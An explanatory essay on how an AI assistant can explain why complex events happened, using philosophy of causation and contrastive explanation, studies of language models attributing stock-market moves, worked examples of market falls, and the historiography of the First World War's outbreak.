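# How an AI assistant should answer questions about why a complex event happened

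## What a why question asks for

A why question is a request for an explanation. If the question is about an event, the explanation usually consists of causes. People now ask AI assistants such questions, many of them about events whose causes experts still dispute. For example, someone may ask why the American stock market fell on 25 November 2026, or why war broke out in Europe in the summer of 1914.

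The question about the market looks easier, since reporters answer it within hours. *AI rout drags Wall Street lower, S&P 500 slumps 2.7%* (Troise, 2026) attributed the day's fall to AI stocks and to fading enthusiasm over Jensen Huang's return to the chipmaker Nvidia. *Stocks tumble as AI sell-off deepens, Fed's preferred inflation gauge rises* (Betz, 2026) also cited AI and other large technology companies, but added new inflation figures and new tariff proposals from the Trump administration. Both reports may be right but incomplete. An assistant that has read them still has to choose among three forms of answer.

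A single account explains an event with one connected causal story. For 25 November, the assistant might write that investors were losing faith in the AI boom and that AI companies are large enough to drag the whole market down with them.

An answer with competing hypotheses gives two or more explanations and the evidence for each. Here the assistant might suggest that investors were pulling out of AI shares, which fits the losses at Nvidia, or that they were reacting to the inflation figures, which came out before the fall.

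An assistant makes its uncertainty explicit by saying how likely an explanation is, or that nobody knows the cause. For example, it might say there is a 70% chance that AI shares were the main reason for a sell-off, or that it isn't clear from the first reports what set off the selling.

An answer about why war broke out in 1914 can take the same forms. The single account usually runs from an assassination in Sarajevo through a chain of ultimatums and mobilisations. An assistant can also combine forms, for example by setting out two hypotheses and giving a probability for each.

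### Kinds of cause

A fire needs both oxygen and a spark, yet people who ask why a house burned down usually want to hear about the spark. The philosopher Lipton starts from this puzzle in *Making a Difference*. The spark is the trigger, the event that set off the outcome at that moment. The oxygen is a background condition, a longer-standing circumstance without which the trigger would not have had its effect. For the First World War, the usual candidate for the trigger is the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on 28 June 1914. The alliances that tied Germany to Austria-Hungary and France to Russia are background conditions.

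Markets have background conditions too. On 20 November 2026, five days before the fall that Troise and Betz described, the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost 3.7%. According to the Associated Press's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026), AI companies move the market far more than other companies do because their market values are so high. Bad news about AI would have lowered the index less if those companies had made up less of it.

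Standing conditions can explain an event, just as triggers can. Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant may explain the famine by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames a standing condition, the government's failure to stock enough food, and both are right. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, makes a similar point about a warped electrical conductor in a power station. Someone who knows nothing about the accident wants to hear what led up to it, perhaps that moisture had condensed in a switch. But if they already know those events, they want to hear about the standing condition that let them cause the damage, such as a strong magnetic field.

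Causes also differ in how much they contribute. A cause is necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it, and sufficient if its presence guaranteed the outcome. Oxygen is necessary for a fire but far from sufficient. The same is true of most causes that historians name for a war, and only a whole set of them together comes close to guaranteeing it.

Calling a cause necessary makes a claim about what would have happened without it. *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock 2007) gives the standard definition, in which one event counterfactually depends on another if and only if the first would not have occurred without the second. Historians often use a weaker version, in which the outcome would have been very unlikely without the cause.

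This test can mislead. If two arsonists set fire to opposite ends of a house, and either fire would have destroyed it, then the destruction depends on neither arsonist, although both are to blame. Whether an event would have happened anyway also depends on how narrowly one describes it. Suppose that German leaders wanted war and would have found another pretext without the Sarajevo assassination. Then war in August 1914 depended on the assassination, but some great European war in that decade did not.

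*Singular and generic causal assertions* (2009) uses the Sarajevo case to distinguish explaining one event from stating a general law. A historian can support the claim that the assassination caused the First World War by tracing what followed, from decisions in several capitals to the mobilisation of troops and then fighting. This does not imply that assassinations regularly lead to wars, and they do not.

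The opposite mistake is to treat a general mechanism as proof of what caused a particular event. It is easier to make, especially for an assistant that has learned from many textbooks. On 19 November 2026 the S&P 500 fell by about 2%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Drops Nearly 2% at the Close* (2026) blamed talk of interest-rate rises at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, on the grounds that higher expected borrowing costs reduce what future earnings are worth today and so lower share prices. That rule is ordinary finance, but it shows only that talk of higher rates could have lowered prices that Thursday. Showing that it did requires evidence from the day itself. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026), attributed the same losses to worries that the AI boom may be over.

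A complex event has many true causes. Each step from the assassination in Sarajevo to the trenches had causes going back decades, and each required several conditions to hold at once. The war might not have come that August if Vienna had not decided to attack Serbia, if Germany had not promised its support, or if Russia had not mobilised, so all three can be causes without contradiction. A person who asks for "the cause" is therefore asking for a selection, which needs some basis.

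### The contrast behind the question

According to the most developed proposal, every why question asks why one thing happened rather than another. The alternative, called the contrast, is usually unstated.

Van Fraassen builds a theory of explanation on this idea. Three things determine which question a person is asking: the topic (the fact to explain), the contrast class (the set of alternatives, including the topic), and the relevance relation (the sort of reason the person wants). "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he ate it rather than a pear, and the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. It can also mean why he ate it rather than refusing it, and the answer would then lie in his motives. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* uses the same example and notes that "because he was hungry" may answer some readings of the question but not others.

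Similarly, the question "Why did war break out in the summer of 1914?" has at least these three readings.

| What the asker compares the war with | An answer that fits |
|---|---|
| War in 1914 rather than in 1912, when there was also fighting in the Balkans | The assassination gave Austria-Hungary an occasion to attack Serbia that it had lacked two years before |
| A war across Europe rather than one between Austria-Hungary and Serbia alone | Russia mobilised in support of Serbia, and the alliances drew in Germany and France |
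| War rather than a negotiated settlement | Austria-Hungary, sure of German support, made demands that it expected Serbia to refuse |

Historians argue about how much weight each of these answers deserves, but each is correct for its own question and poor for at least one of the other questions. The alliances are the clearest example, because they already existed in 1912 and so cannot explain why the war came in 1914 rather than 1912.

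That last piece of reasoning follows a rule that Lipton proposes. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, one should cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case of the second. If there was no drought last year, this year's drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than last year, but not why India had a famine when another country where the rains also failed did not. Lipton arrives at the rule by objecting to the philosopher David Lewis, who had suggested citing a cause of what happened that would not have been a cause of the alternative. Lewis explained going to Monash University rather than to Oxford by an invitation from Monash. If Oxford had sent an invitation too, the one from Monash would no longer explain the choice, but it would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have been a cause of going to Oxford.

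Lipton acknowledges that two real cases usually differ in more than one respect, and that the rule does not rank the differences. For example, both the assassination and Germany's readiness to back an Austrian attack distinguish 1914 from 1912. Fixing the contrast rules out many candidate causes but rarely leaves exactly one.

The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer extended the idea from explanation to causation itself in 2005. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, van Fraassen's work inspired the view that a cause produces one effect rather than another, and Hitchcock's work suggested comparing the cause with an alternative too. Schaffer combines them, so that a full causal claim has four terms: this rather than that caused one outcome rather than another. For example, shares might go up when a central bank raises interest rates by a quarter of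 a percentage point and investors had expected half a point. The quarter-point rise *rather than a half-point rise* made shares go up rather than down, but the quarter-point rise *rather than no rise* probably did not.

Other philosophers resist this step. They hold that whether one event caused another is a fact that does not depend on what anyone has in mind. An assistant does not have to take a side, because even if the true causes are fixed, which ones to mention still depends on the comparison.

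Knowing the contrast also helps in judging an answer. Van Fraassen, who says he is less confident about this part of the theory, considers how probable the proposed reason is and how far it favours what happened over the alternatives. A reason can favour an outcome without making it likely. In van Fraassen's numerical example, ten outcomes each begin with a probability of 9.9%. The explanation lowers the probability of the one that occurred to 9.0%, but it lowers each of the others to a small fraction of 1%, so the actual outcome is now far more probable than any of them. Similarly, a good explanation of a market crash or a war can show why it happened rather than the alternatives, even if the event remains improbable.

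Van Fraassen also asks whether another answer makes the proposed one irrelevant. At one university, women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Within each department, the rates were about the same. If an applicant named Janet was turned down, her sex adds nothing to the explanation once we know which department she applied to.

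### How people and language models infer the contrast

When the contrast is unstated, as it usually is, the listener has to guess it. When asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the question was why he robbed anything at all. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses this story to introduce an experiment on how people guess the contrast and whether language models guess it in the same way.

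The study used 15 short texts, three versions each of five everyday scenarios, and had 200 participants in the United States. In one text about two people, Sally and Frank, only Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Sally opens the window. The question "Why did Sally open the window?" could mean why Sally, and not Frank, opened it, why she opened it instead of leaving it shut, or why she did not turn on the air conditioning. About a quarter of the participants chose the meaning they thought the questioner had in mind. The rest were split into three groups. One judged which event could happen next, another judged which alternative was closest to what had happened, and the third judged which alternative could have happened instead.

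The judgements about what could have happened instead best predicted which meaning people chose. Across all the options, their correlation with people's choices was 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand. Besch and Gerstenberg call this measure "hindsight expectation". The participants were using the outcome as a clue, which is different from hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. Learning that Sally opened the window suggests that she was hot too, or wanted to do Frank a favour, which makes it more natural to wonder why she did not choose the better remedy.

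Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the same texts to four language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from 2025, and the older or smaller Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model answered every item 50 times, giving a single letter each time.

| Model | Texts (of 15) on which it matched people's most common choice | Variation in its choices that its own hindsight judgements account for | Distance from people's choices (lower is closer) |
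|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 | 31% | 1.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 37% | 1.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 16% | 2.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 3% | 2.63 |

With three options per text, blind guessing would match about five times in 15, and Qwen2.5-7B did about that well. The two larger models did much better, and the gap between them is too small to mean anything. But neither came near the agreement among people. When the researchers split the human participants in half and compared the halves, the distance was only 0.86. The models' judgements about what could have happened also didn't reliably predict which contrast they picked. Besch and Gerstenberg infer that the models follow probable word sequences that happen to overlap with human choices. That inference goes further than the data, which show that two sets of answers are inconsistent but not why.

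These numbers call for some caution because, by December 2026, all four models are well behind the best available, and the single-letter format gave them no room to reason. The scenarios also concern small domestic actions and list the possible contrasts, whereas an assistant asked about the First World War gets no such list. The finding about people probably generalizes better. It suggests that someone who asks why shares fell is comparing that day with an ordinary one on which they barely moved. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who use chatbots may need to state the contrast themselves. Few will, so the assistant will usually have to work it out.

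### Settling the question before answering it

An assistant should first check that the event happened as the person describes it. According to van Fraassen, anyone who asks a why question assumes that the topic is true, that the alternatives in the contrast class are false, and that at least one reason of the relevant sort exists. A reply that denies one of these assumptions is a corrective answer, and AI laboratories have published rules on when a model should give one.

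Questions about markets often assume something that didn't happen. Somebody might ask why shares opened sharply lower on 19 November 2026, but 24/7 Wall St. reported that all three major indexes opened higher and held their gains through the morning. The fall came later in the day, so an answer that used overnight news to explain a lower open would be wrong. Figures also go out of date quickly. Troise's article, with 2.7% in its headline, appeared before noon in New York, so an assistant answering that evening needs the closing figure.

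An assistant should be just as suspicious of the assumption that a suitable reason exists. Van Fraassen imagines being asked why he got up at seven. The milkman's clatter is a good answer if the questioner wants to know what led up to it, but if the questioner wants a motive, the answer is "No reason, really", because he got up from habit. Similarly, when someone asks which piece of news brought the market down, there may be no such piece of news.

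Once the facts are established, the assistant has to work out what period the question covers. AI shares had been falling for days before 25 November, so a person who asks about "the fall" on that date may mean the one session or the whole slide. Inflation figures published that morning can help explain only that session's fall. A question about 1914 may concern the five weeks after the assassination or the decades before it. The asker's purpose matters too. A student whose essay title mentions long-term causes needs the background conditions, while a reader puzzled that a murder in Bosnia led to fighting in Belgium needs the steps in between. Someone deciding whether to sell their savings may care less about the trigger than about whether the conditions behind the fall still hold.

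The assistant can usually work out which comparison the person has in mind without asking. Earlier messages and the wording of the question often make it clear. When they don't, the assistant can work out what it would answer under each plausible reading. If the answers agree, it doesn't need to ask. If they differ only slightly, it can state the comparison it is using ("compared with a normal day's trading...") so the person can object. Clarifying questions delay the answer and are irritating when asked every time, so the assistant should ask one only when the readings lead to materially different answers and nothing in the conversation favours one of them.

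Settling the question also makes it clear what any stated confidence refers to. An assistant is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about seven in ten of the explanations it calls 70% likely should turn out to be correct. Researchers have formulas for scoring this, but they can't be applied to a claim such as "AI caused the fall, 70%" until it is clear which fall is meant and what the comparison is. Even a well-calibrated assistant can be unhelpful. It could explain every bad day on the market by saying that investors had become more pessimistic, which is nearly always true but tells the person almost nothing.

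## Explaining a market move on the day it happens

An assistant asked why shares fell today can nearly always find a reason, because some bad news comes out every trading day. Telling whether that news accounts for the fall is much harder. Economists have spent decades measuring how much of a price movement anyone can explain, and most of their estimates are low.

### How much of a price movement anyone can explain

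*R^2* (Roll, 1988) tested how well the share price movements of large companies can be explained in hindsight. The title refers to a statistic, normally between 0 and 1, that gives the proportion of the variation in returns that a set of explanations accounts for. Roll's explanations were economic influences on the whole market, the returns of other companies in the same industry, and public news about the company. On average, they accounted for about 35% of the variation in monthly returns and only 20% of the variation in daily returns.

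Roll also dropped every date close to a report about the company in the financial press. If such reports caused most of the unexplained movement, the fit should have been much better on the remaining days. It hardly improved, although dropping the news dates did change how often extreme moves occurred. Shares evidently move a good deal on days without press reports about the company, perhaps because a large investor needs cash.

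A question about the whole market is harder in one respect, because "the market fell" can't be the answer. Niederhoffer (1971) and Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1989) started from the biggest market moves and looked for news that could explain them. *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (Baker, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) describes the conclusions of these classic studies as mixed.

AI models can now explain somewhat more, at least on days when a company reports its earnings. The usual measure on such days is the earnings surprise, the gap between reported earnings per share and analysts' forecasts, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in same-day share prices. Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, tried to explain more of it with models that write down rules about what moves prices. They tested three frontier models on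 nearly 2,000 announcements from late 2025, and the best explained about 17%, according to UChicago News' *How AI is starting to explain stock-price moves*. The test ran live, so no model could have learned the outcomes in training.

The models captured details missing from the earnings figures, such as executives' guidance about the future and the way they talked about the results. They also learned that investors often expect good news, so record profits or 20% growth may not move a share price at all. An assistant should therefore check what analysts had forecast before it attributes a rise to "strong earnings".

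A figure of 17% still leaves most of the movement unexplained. If a company's shares typically move 5% on the day it reports, the typical error that remains after an explanation is 5% × √(1 − 0.17), or about 4.6%. Earnings days are also a favourable case, because everyone knows when the news arrived and what it was about.

### What newspapers name as the cause

Baker and colleagues instead looked at what journalists thought had happened. Their study, revised in 2025, covers 8,049 large daily moves in 19 national stock markets. For the United States, they counted any rise or fall of at least 2.5%, which gave 1,179 moves between 1900 and 2023, or nine to ten a year. These days make up 3.5% of trading days but account for half of the variation in returns, measured by squaring each day's return.

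For each move, trained readers found newspaper articles published before the market reopened. They assigned the journalist's explanation to one of 17 categories, including one for moves with an unknown cause or no explanation. They also noted how confident the journalist sounded and how easy the article was to classify. Baker and colleagues' "clarity" score combines these two ratings with how often different readings agreed and whether the journalist gave an explanation.

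Some days score high for obvious reasons. On one, the American market jumped more than 3% after the Federal Reserve announced a surprise interest rate cut. On another, it dropped 2.5% at the opening after an unexpectedly bad employment report. But the study also includes two days when the market made a large move with no clear cause, and journalists did not suggest one. Across the American sample since 1900, 17% of large moves had no identifiable reason. In both the United States and Britain, that share fell from about 35% to 10% over the past 90 years.

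Journalists find smaller moves harder to explain.

| American trading days | Next-day newspaper accounts that gave no explanation |
|---|---|
| Moves of more than 2.5%, 1945–2019 | 9.6% |
| Moves of 2.0% to 2.5%, 1945–2019 | 17.2% |
| Small random sample of days without a large move | 43% |

The last row matters most for an assistant, although its sample is small. People also ask about ordinary days, when professional reporters who could phone traders often had no explanation to give. An assistant that always gives an explanation is claiming to know more than those reporters did.

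The explanations that journalists did give for ordinary days also deserve some suspicion. A reporter knows which way the market went before choosing among the day's news items. CJR's *Memoirs of a Markets Reporter* (2011) gives an example from August 2011, when investors were waiting for a speech by Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve. The Dow Jones index gained about 450 points on the Tuesday and Wednesday before the speech, and news outlets credited hopes that Bernanke would announce more support for the economy. Shares fell on Thursday, and the consensus was that the optimism had faded. Bernanke had not yet spoken, so the same pending speech was used to explain both the rise and the fall, and readers learned very little about the cause of either.

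Agreement between newspapers does not prove an explanation is right either, since their reporters may rely on the same sources. A strategist at the bank UBS told CJR that people latch on to whichever explanation becomes popular, even if it oversimplifies.

Baker and colleagues recognise that journalists may be biased, so they compared their classifications with the dates of Federal Reserve announcements, statistical releases and elections, and with the industries whose shares moved most. These checks support the classifications as a whole, but they can't prove that the explanation for any one day is right, because nobody observes what the market would have done that day without the news. Baker and colleagues attribute the fall in unexplained moves partly to better information about companies and the economy, and partly to more professional financial reporting. The second reason makes the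 fall hard to interpret, because more professional reporters may identify the true cause more often, or may only offer an explanation more often.

An assistant should still tell people when a large move has no clear cause. Baker and colleagues found that markets were more volatile for at least two weeks before and after moves with unclear causes than around moves with clear ones. Someone deciding whether to sell may find that more useful than a doubtful explanation based on the day's news.

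### Explanations from models that have seen the price

*Explaining Realized Returns* (Kelly, Su and Zhang, 2026) uses generative AI to revisit Roll's question forty years later. According to *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026), it explains the market's returns using the reasons given in daily market summaries. An assistant does something similar when it reads the evening's reports and answers a question about the day. But the people who write such summaries already know how the day ended, so a close fit between their reasons and the returns could mean that they found the causes, or that they chose reasons to suit the outcome.

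Dehkordi and colleagues tried to separate these two possibilities for individual companies in the S&P 500. They used decision models, which are language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. One was Laya-Fin, an open model they had trained on news and returns from 2024 and 2025. Another was d1-ultra, a commercial model released in October 2026. The test covered January to July 2026.

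The researchers added information in steps. They started with the movements of the market and the company's sector, which explained 25.3% of the total daily variance, not far from Roll's 20%. They then gave the models the day's news about each company, with names and every mention of a price move removed. The news explained only 0.25% of the remaining variance with Laya-Fin and 0.82% with d1-ultra. Finally, they showed d1-ultra how the share price had actually moved and asked what explained the move. Adding its answer raised the figure to 15.8%, or 37.5% counting only days with news.

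The increase from 0.82% to 15.8% came from showing the model the outcome, so Dehkordi and colleagues call the second figure an attribution and not a forecast. Someone who reads no news but knows whether each share rose or fell that day could guess the average rise for every share that rose and the average fall for every share that fell. If price moves follow a bell curve, these guesses would explain 2/π of the variance, or about 64%. A model can therefore reach 15.8% without understanding why anything happened.

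An assistant is in the same position when someone asks in the evening why shares fell. It knows the direction and can look for bad news to match. If shares had risen, it could have picked a different story from the same day's papers.

Dehkordi and colleagues also checked whether the explained moves lasted. If an explanation identifies a real change in what a company is worth, the new price should hold, while a move without such a reason is more likely to reverse. The explained moves lasted no longer than the others. This is only weak evidence against the explanations, because the study found no clear reversal of price moves in general.

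The figures for news alone measure how much these models could predict from the titles and snippets in one news feed, so they don't show that news causes less than 1% of price movements. On days with a scheduled earnings report, d1-ultra's readings matched the day's moves much better than on other days, which fits Koijen and Levy's result. A better model with the full text of the news would probably explain more.

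The models were also overconfident. When the commercial models forecast a share's performance over five days, their stated probabilities differed from their actual success rates by an average of 21 to 36 percentage points. Explaining a past move is a different task, but there is no reason to assume a model's confidence is more reliable there.

### One explanation for many events

A model can also go wrong by giving the same plausible explanation for every event of a certain kind. *Can LLMs Understand What They Predict?* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with LUCID, a benchmark of 937 events that the *Guardian* reported between 2018 and 2025. For each event, a model received the headline, a short summary and the values of 20 financial indicators, such as share indexes, gold, oil and the dollar, over the previous 63 trading days.

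The model then drew a causal graph, with arrows from the event to the indicators it affected directly, and from those to others. It marked each arrow as positive or negative and briefly explained the mechanism.

Nobody knows the true graph for a real event, so Zheng and colleagues measured whether the graphs were useful. They had another model, Qwen3.8-27B, forecast the indicators for the next 7 or 15 days, once from past prices alone and once with the graph added. A graph that captures how the event affects markets should make the second forecast better.

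| Model that drew the graph | Change in average forecast error | Change in distance from the actual distribution of returns | Explanations of direct effects reused word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +4.0% | −2.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | +0.9% | +6.1% | 0.05% |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.9% | +3.3% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.3% | +0.1% | 7.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.5% | +3.7% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.7% | +6.9% | 42.7% |

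A minus sign in the middle columns means that the graph helped. No model's graphs improved both measures, and most made the forecasts worse.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the forecasting model could use graphs by giving it ones they had built with hindsight, from what the indicators did after each event. Its average forecast error fell by 13.6%, so it can use a good graph. Graphs built from the outcome are a very demanding comparison, though. GPT-5 and Gemini-3.6-Flash also ran with their reasoning set low, and all six models are weaker than the best models of December 2026. The results are therefore more useful for learning how to test an explanation than for judging what current assistants can do.

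Llama-3.1-8B used the same explanation, "Investors seek safe-haven assets, increasing gold demand", for 87 different events. One was the crash of 12 March 2020, when some investors were selling gold to raise cash. Another was a report in February 2022 that Russia was withdrawing some troops from the Ukrainian border, which made gold less attractive as a refuge. The explanation describes a real mechanism, but it doesn't show that the mechanism operated on those days. The model also sometimes contradicted itself. For one event, it wrote that the dollar would strengthen but marked the arrow to the dollar as negative.

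Gemini-3.6-Flash almost never repeated itself word for word, but its graphs did not improve the forecasts overall, so varied wording does not guarantee that an explanation fits the event. An assistant can test its draft by asking whether the same sentence would explain a different day equally well. If it would, the draft needs a fact from the day in question, such as the time of an announcement or the size of the surprise.

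Investors already receive automated explanations of market moves. The American brokerage Robinhood offers Cortex Digests, short AI-written summaries for popular shares, funds and cryptocurrencies. A version for the customer's own portfolio may mention what contributed to its recent movement. According to Robinhood's *Cortex Digests methodology*, the system uses news from providers such as Benzinga and MT Newswires, research reports, analyst ratings, live market data, customers' trading activity and technical indicators. It writes new summaries when news breaks.

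Robinhood also says that guardrails check factual consistency, style and compliance, and it warns that "accuracy is not guaranteed". Those checks may catch an invented figure or a misreported announcement. But every fact in a summary can be correct and the stated cause still wrong, and Robinhood describes no check for that in its documentation. The general disclaimer doesn't help much, because it applies equally to a clear reaction to an announcement and to a guess about a move on a quiet afternoon. It would be more useful to say in each summary how strong the evidence is for its explanation.

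### Working through two falls

Suppose a share index falls 0.6% on a Monday and 4% that Wednesday. Over the previous six months, the standard deviation of its daily returns, a measure of how far a typical day's return lies from the average, was 0.9%.

| | Monday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the fall | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Course of the day | Slow decline from opening to close | Down 0.2% at 2:00 p.m., 2.9% at 2:10 p.m. and 4.0% at the close |
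| News | A weak housing report at 10:00 a.m. | At 2:00 p.m. the central bank raises interest rates by half a percentage point, when investors had expected no change |
| Related assets | Bonds, gold and the dollar barely move | Short-term bond yields and the dollar jump at 2:00 p.m. |

The assistant should first compare each fall with the usual daily variation. Monday's fall is 0.7 standard deviations. If returns follow a bell curve, the index drops at least that far on about one day in four. Wednesday's fall is 4.4 standard deviations, which a bell curve would make almost impossible. Real markets produce large moves far more often than that, so counting how many past days were as bad is a safer way to judge a big fall.

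The comparison should also use recent data, because volatility changes. During the AI sell-off of late November 2026, a day with a 0.6% fall would have been calm.

Questions about a single company need an extra step, which is to subtract what the market and the sector did. Dehkordi and colleagues use this formula:

own move = share's return − (market sensitivity × market's return) − (sector sensitivity × (sector's return − market's return))

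Suppose a company's shares fall 3% on a day when the market falls 2% and its sector falls 2.5%. If the shares have a sensitivity of 1.2 to the market and 0.5 to the sector's move relative to the market, the market accounts for 2.4 points of the fall and the sector for another 0.25. That leaves 0.35 points for news about the company. An assistant that blamed the whole 3% on a lawsuit reported that morning would be badly wrong, even if the lawsuit had done some harm.

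The assistant can next consider timing. On Wednesday the index lost 2.7 percentage points in the ten minutes after the announcement. To judge how unusual that is, the assistant can scale the daily standard deviation of 0.9% down to ten minutes. The American market is open for 390 minutes a day, so if price changes accumulate like random steps, the ten-minute standard deviation is 0.9% times the square root of 10/390, or about 0.14%. The drop was nearly 19 times that size. The rule is rough, but the gap is too large for that to matter. An unrelated cause would be very unlikely to produce such a drop in those same ten minutes.

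Nothing similar happened on Monday. The housing report came out at 10:00 a.m., and the index kept falling at the same slow pace. A newspaper might still write that shares fell on weak housing data, but the assistant shouldn't repeat the claim just because it was published.

To check the timing, the assistant needs to know when the information first became public, which may be well before the article it found. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.57 million articles about roughly 3,000 American companies and found that 55% were follow-up coverage of a story already running. Prices mostly moved in the direction of the news before publication or on the same day. Some of this apparent early movement arises because journalists also write about moves that have already happened. For earnings news, the average move from five days before publication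 to the end of publication day was 1.41%. Counting only the first report of each story reduced this to 1.02%.

Dehkordi and colleagues found that the commercial models' readings of news published before the opening matched the change in price between the previous close and the opening, but not later price movements. The study covers single companies, not the whole market, but an assistant should still be especially wary of explaining an afternoon fall by news published before the opening.

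The third check is whether related assets moved as they should if the explanation is right. An unexpected rise in interest rates should push up short-term bond yields at once and usually strengthens the currency, and both happened on Wednesday. If yields had stayed flat, the assistant would have had good reason to doubt the explanation, even if the timing fitted well.

Gold is harder to interpret. The reporter in CJR points out that when shares and gold fall together, the same headlines can't explain why investors are avoiding both risk and safety. The warning is sensible but has exceptions, such as March 2020, when investors sold gold because they needed cash. An unexpected move in a related asset is a reason to look further, but it doesn't refute the explanation on its own.

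The assistant can now write its answers. For Monday:

> The index fell 0.6% today, which is normal. It drops at least that much on about one trading day in four. I couldn't find any news that matches the timing of the decline, and small moves like this often have no single cause.

If the person has read about the housing report, the assistant can add that the index was already falling and did not react when the report came out. CJR's reporter regretted writing that share futures were rising "on" a plan by President Obama and would have preferred "ahead of" his speech. "Ahead of" is more accurate, but many readers will still take the speech to be the cause, so it is better to say plainly that nothing connects the two.

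For Wednesday:

> Shares fell 4%, mainly because the central bank unexpectedly raised interest rates by half a percentage point at 2 p.m. About two thirds of the fall came in the next ten minutes, and short-term bond yields jumped at the same moment. It's less clear why the selling continued until the close.

This answer gives a single explanation confidently because the evidence supports it. Its last sentence limits that confidence to what the assistant checked. The announcement triggered the fall, but the timing doesn't show why shares fell by 4% rather than 1%. That may have depended on background conditions, such as high share prices or investors who had borrowed heavily. If the person asks about the size of the fall, the assistant needs evidence about those conditions too.

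Many real questions fall between these two cases. The S&P 500's loss of 2.7% on 25 November 2026 was too large to dismiss as ordinary variation, but reporters named more than one cause. The assistant could start by working out which companies accounted for the loss. If AI companies made up 40% of the index and fell by 5% on average, they would account for 2 of the 2.7 percentage points, and the other companies would have fallen by about 1.2% on average.

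This arithmetic shows which shares fell, but not why. Investors may have sold AI companies because they had lost faith in AI, or because that morning's inflation figures made them expect higher interest rates. The assistant can check how bond yields and share futures moved when the figures came out. If they barely moved, inflation is a weak explanation. If they moved sharply, both explanations remain plausible, and the assistant should give both with the evidence for each.

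## Explaining why a war began

Historians of the First World War have far better evidence than a reporter explaining a fall in share prices. They have studied letters, minutes and telegrams from most of the governments involved for more than a century, yet they still disagree about why the war began. With some other wars, such as the American Civil War, specialists have largely settled the question but the public still argues about it. An assistant has to know whether specialists still disagree or whether the dispute is mainly among the public.

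Hardly anyone disputes the main events of the summer of 1914, known as the July Crisis.

| Date in 1914 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 June | Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, kills Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo |
| 5–6 July | Germany promises Austria-Hungary its full support against Serbia (the "blank cheque") |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary sends Serbia an ultimatum |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
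| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilisation |
| 1–3 August | Germany declares war on Russia and then on France |
| 4 August | German troops invade Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany |

### A century of argument about 1914

In Article 231 of the Treaty of Versailles (1919), the victors made Germany accept that it and its allies had imposed the war through their aggression and were responsible for the damage it caused. According to Mulligan's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (2016), American negotiators drafted the article to give reparations claims a legal basis. The German foreign minister turned this statement about liability into one about national honour by denouncing it as the "war guilt clause".

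The victors could point to Germany's declarations of war and its invasion of Belgium. They also had papers by Germany's former ambassador in London, which appeared in the press in 1918 and suggested that German leaders had been ready to risk war with Britain. But they reached their verdict when most diplomatic records were still secret.

The German Foreign Office set up a section to attack the article, and in the 1920s it published more than forty volumes of documents. The editors left out some of Kaiser Wilhelm II's revealing comments and falsified other documents. Their decision to begin the collection with documents from the 1870s shaped the debate less obviously, because historians who started there saw decades of rivalry between the great powers, and the war looked like its natural result. Other governments responded by publishing their own selections of documents.

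American historians were among the first to work through all this material. In *The Origins of the World War*, Fay (1928) called the system of secret alliances the greatest underlying cause and rejected the verdict of Versailles. He held Austria-Hungary more responsible than any other power for the immediate outbreak, because its foreign minister had written the ultimatum hoping Serbia would reject it. But he also thought Serbia's prime minister had known of the assassination plot and failed to warn Vienna. In his view, Russia made a European war inevitable by mobilising while Germany was still pressing Austria-Hungary to accept mediation.

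The French historian Pierre Renouvin disagreed, giving most weight to the willingness of German and Austro-Hungarian leaders to risk war rather than to the Russian mobilisation. Fay's account also depends less on alliances than its reputation suggests. He doubted that alliances, armaments and nationalism would have led to war without the assassination, so he treated them as background conditions and the assassination as the trigger.

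The German historian Fritz Fischer reopened the dispute in 1961. He argued that German leaders had planned a war of aggression from December 1912, when the Kaiser met his military chiefs in what historians call the War Council. He said they feared reform at home and isolation abroad, and saw war as a way out. He used German government records to show that they had enlarged the army and encouraged aggressive nationalism after that meeting.

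Fischer's conservative opponents, led by Gerhard Ritter, replied that many of his documents could be read in other ways. The Kaiser's marginal notes on reports, for example, could reveal plans for war or merely his temper. Ritter also objected to Fischer's method, because he believed that governments made foreign policy mainly in response to other states. A lasting criticism is that Fischer paid too little attention to those states. According to *Guilt or Responsibility?* (Mombauer, 2015), few historians fully accepted the idea of a premeditated war, but by the 1980s most agreed that Germany bore more responsibility than the other great powers.

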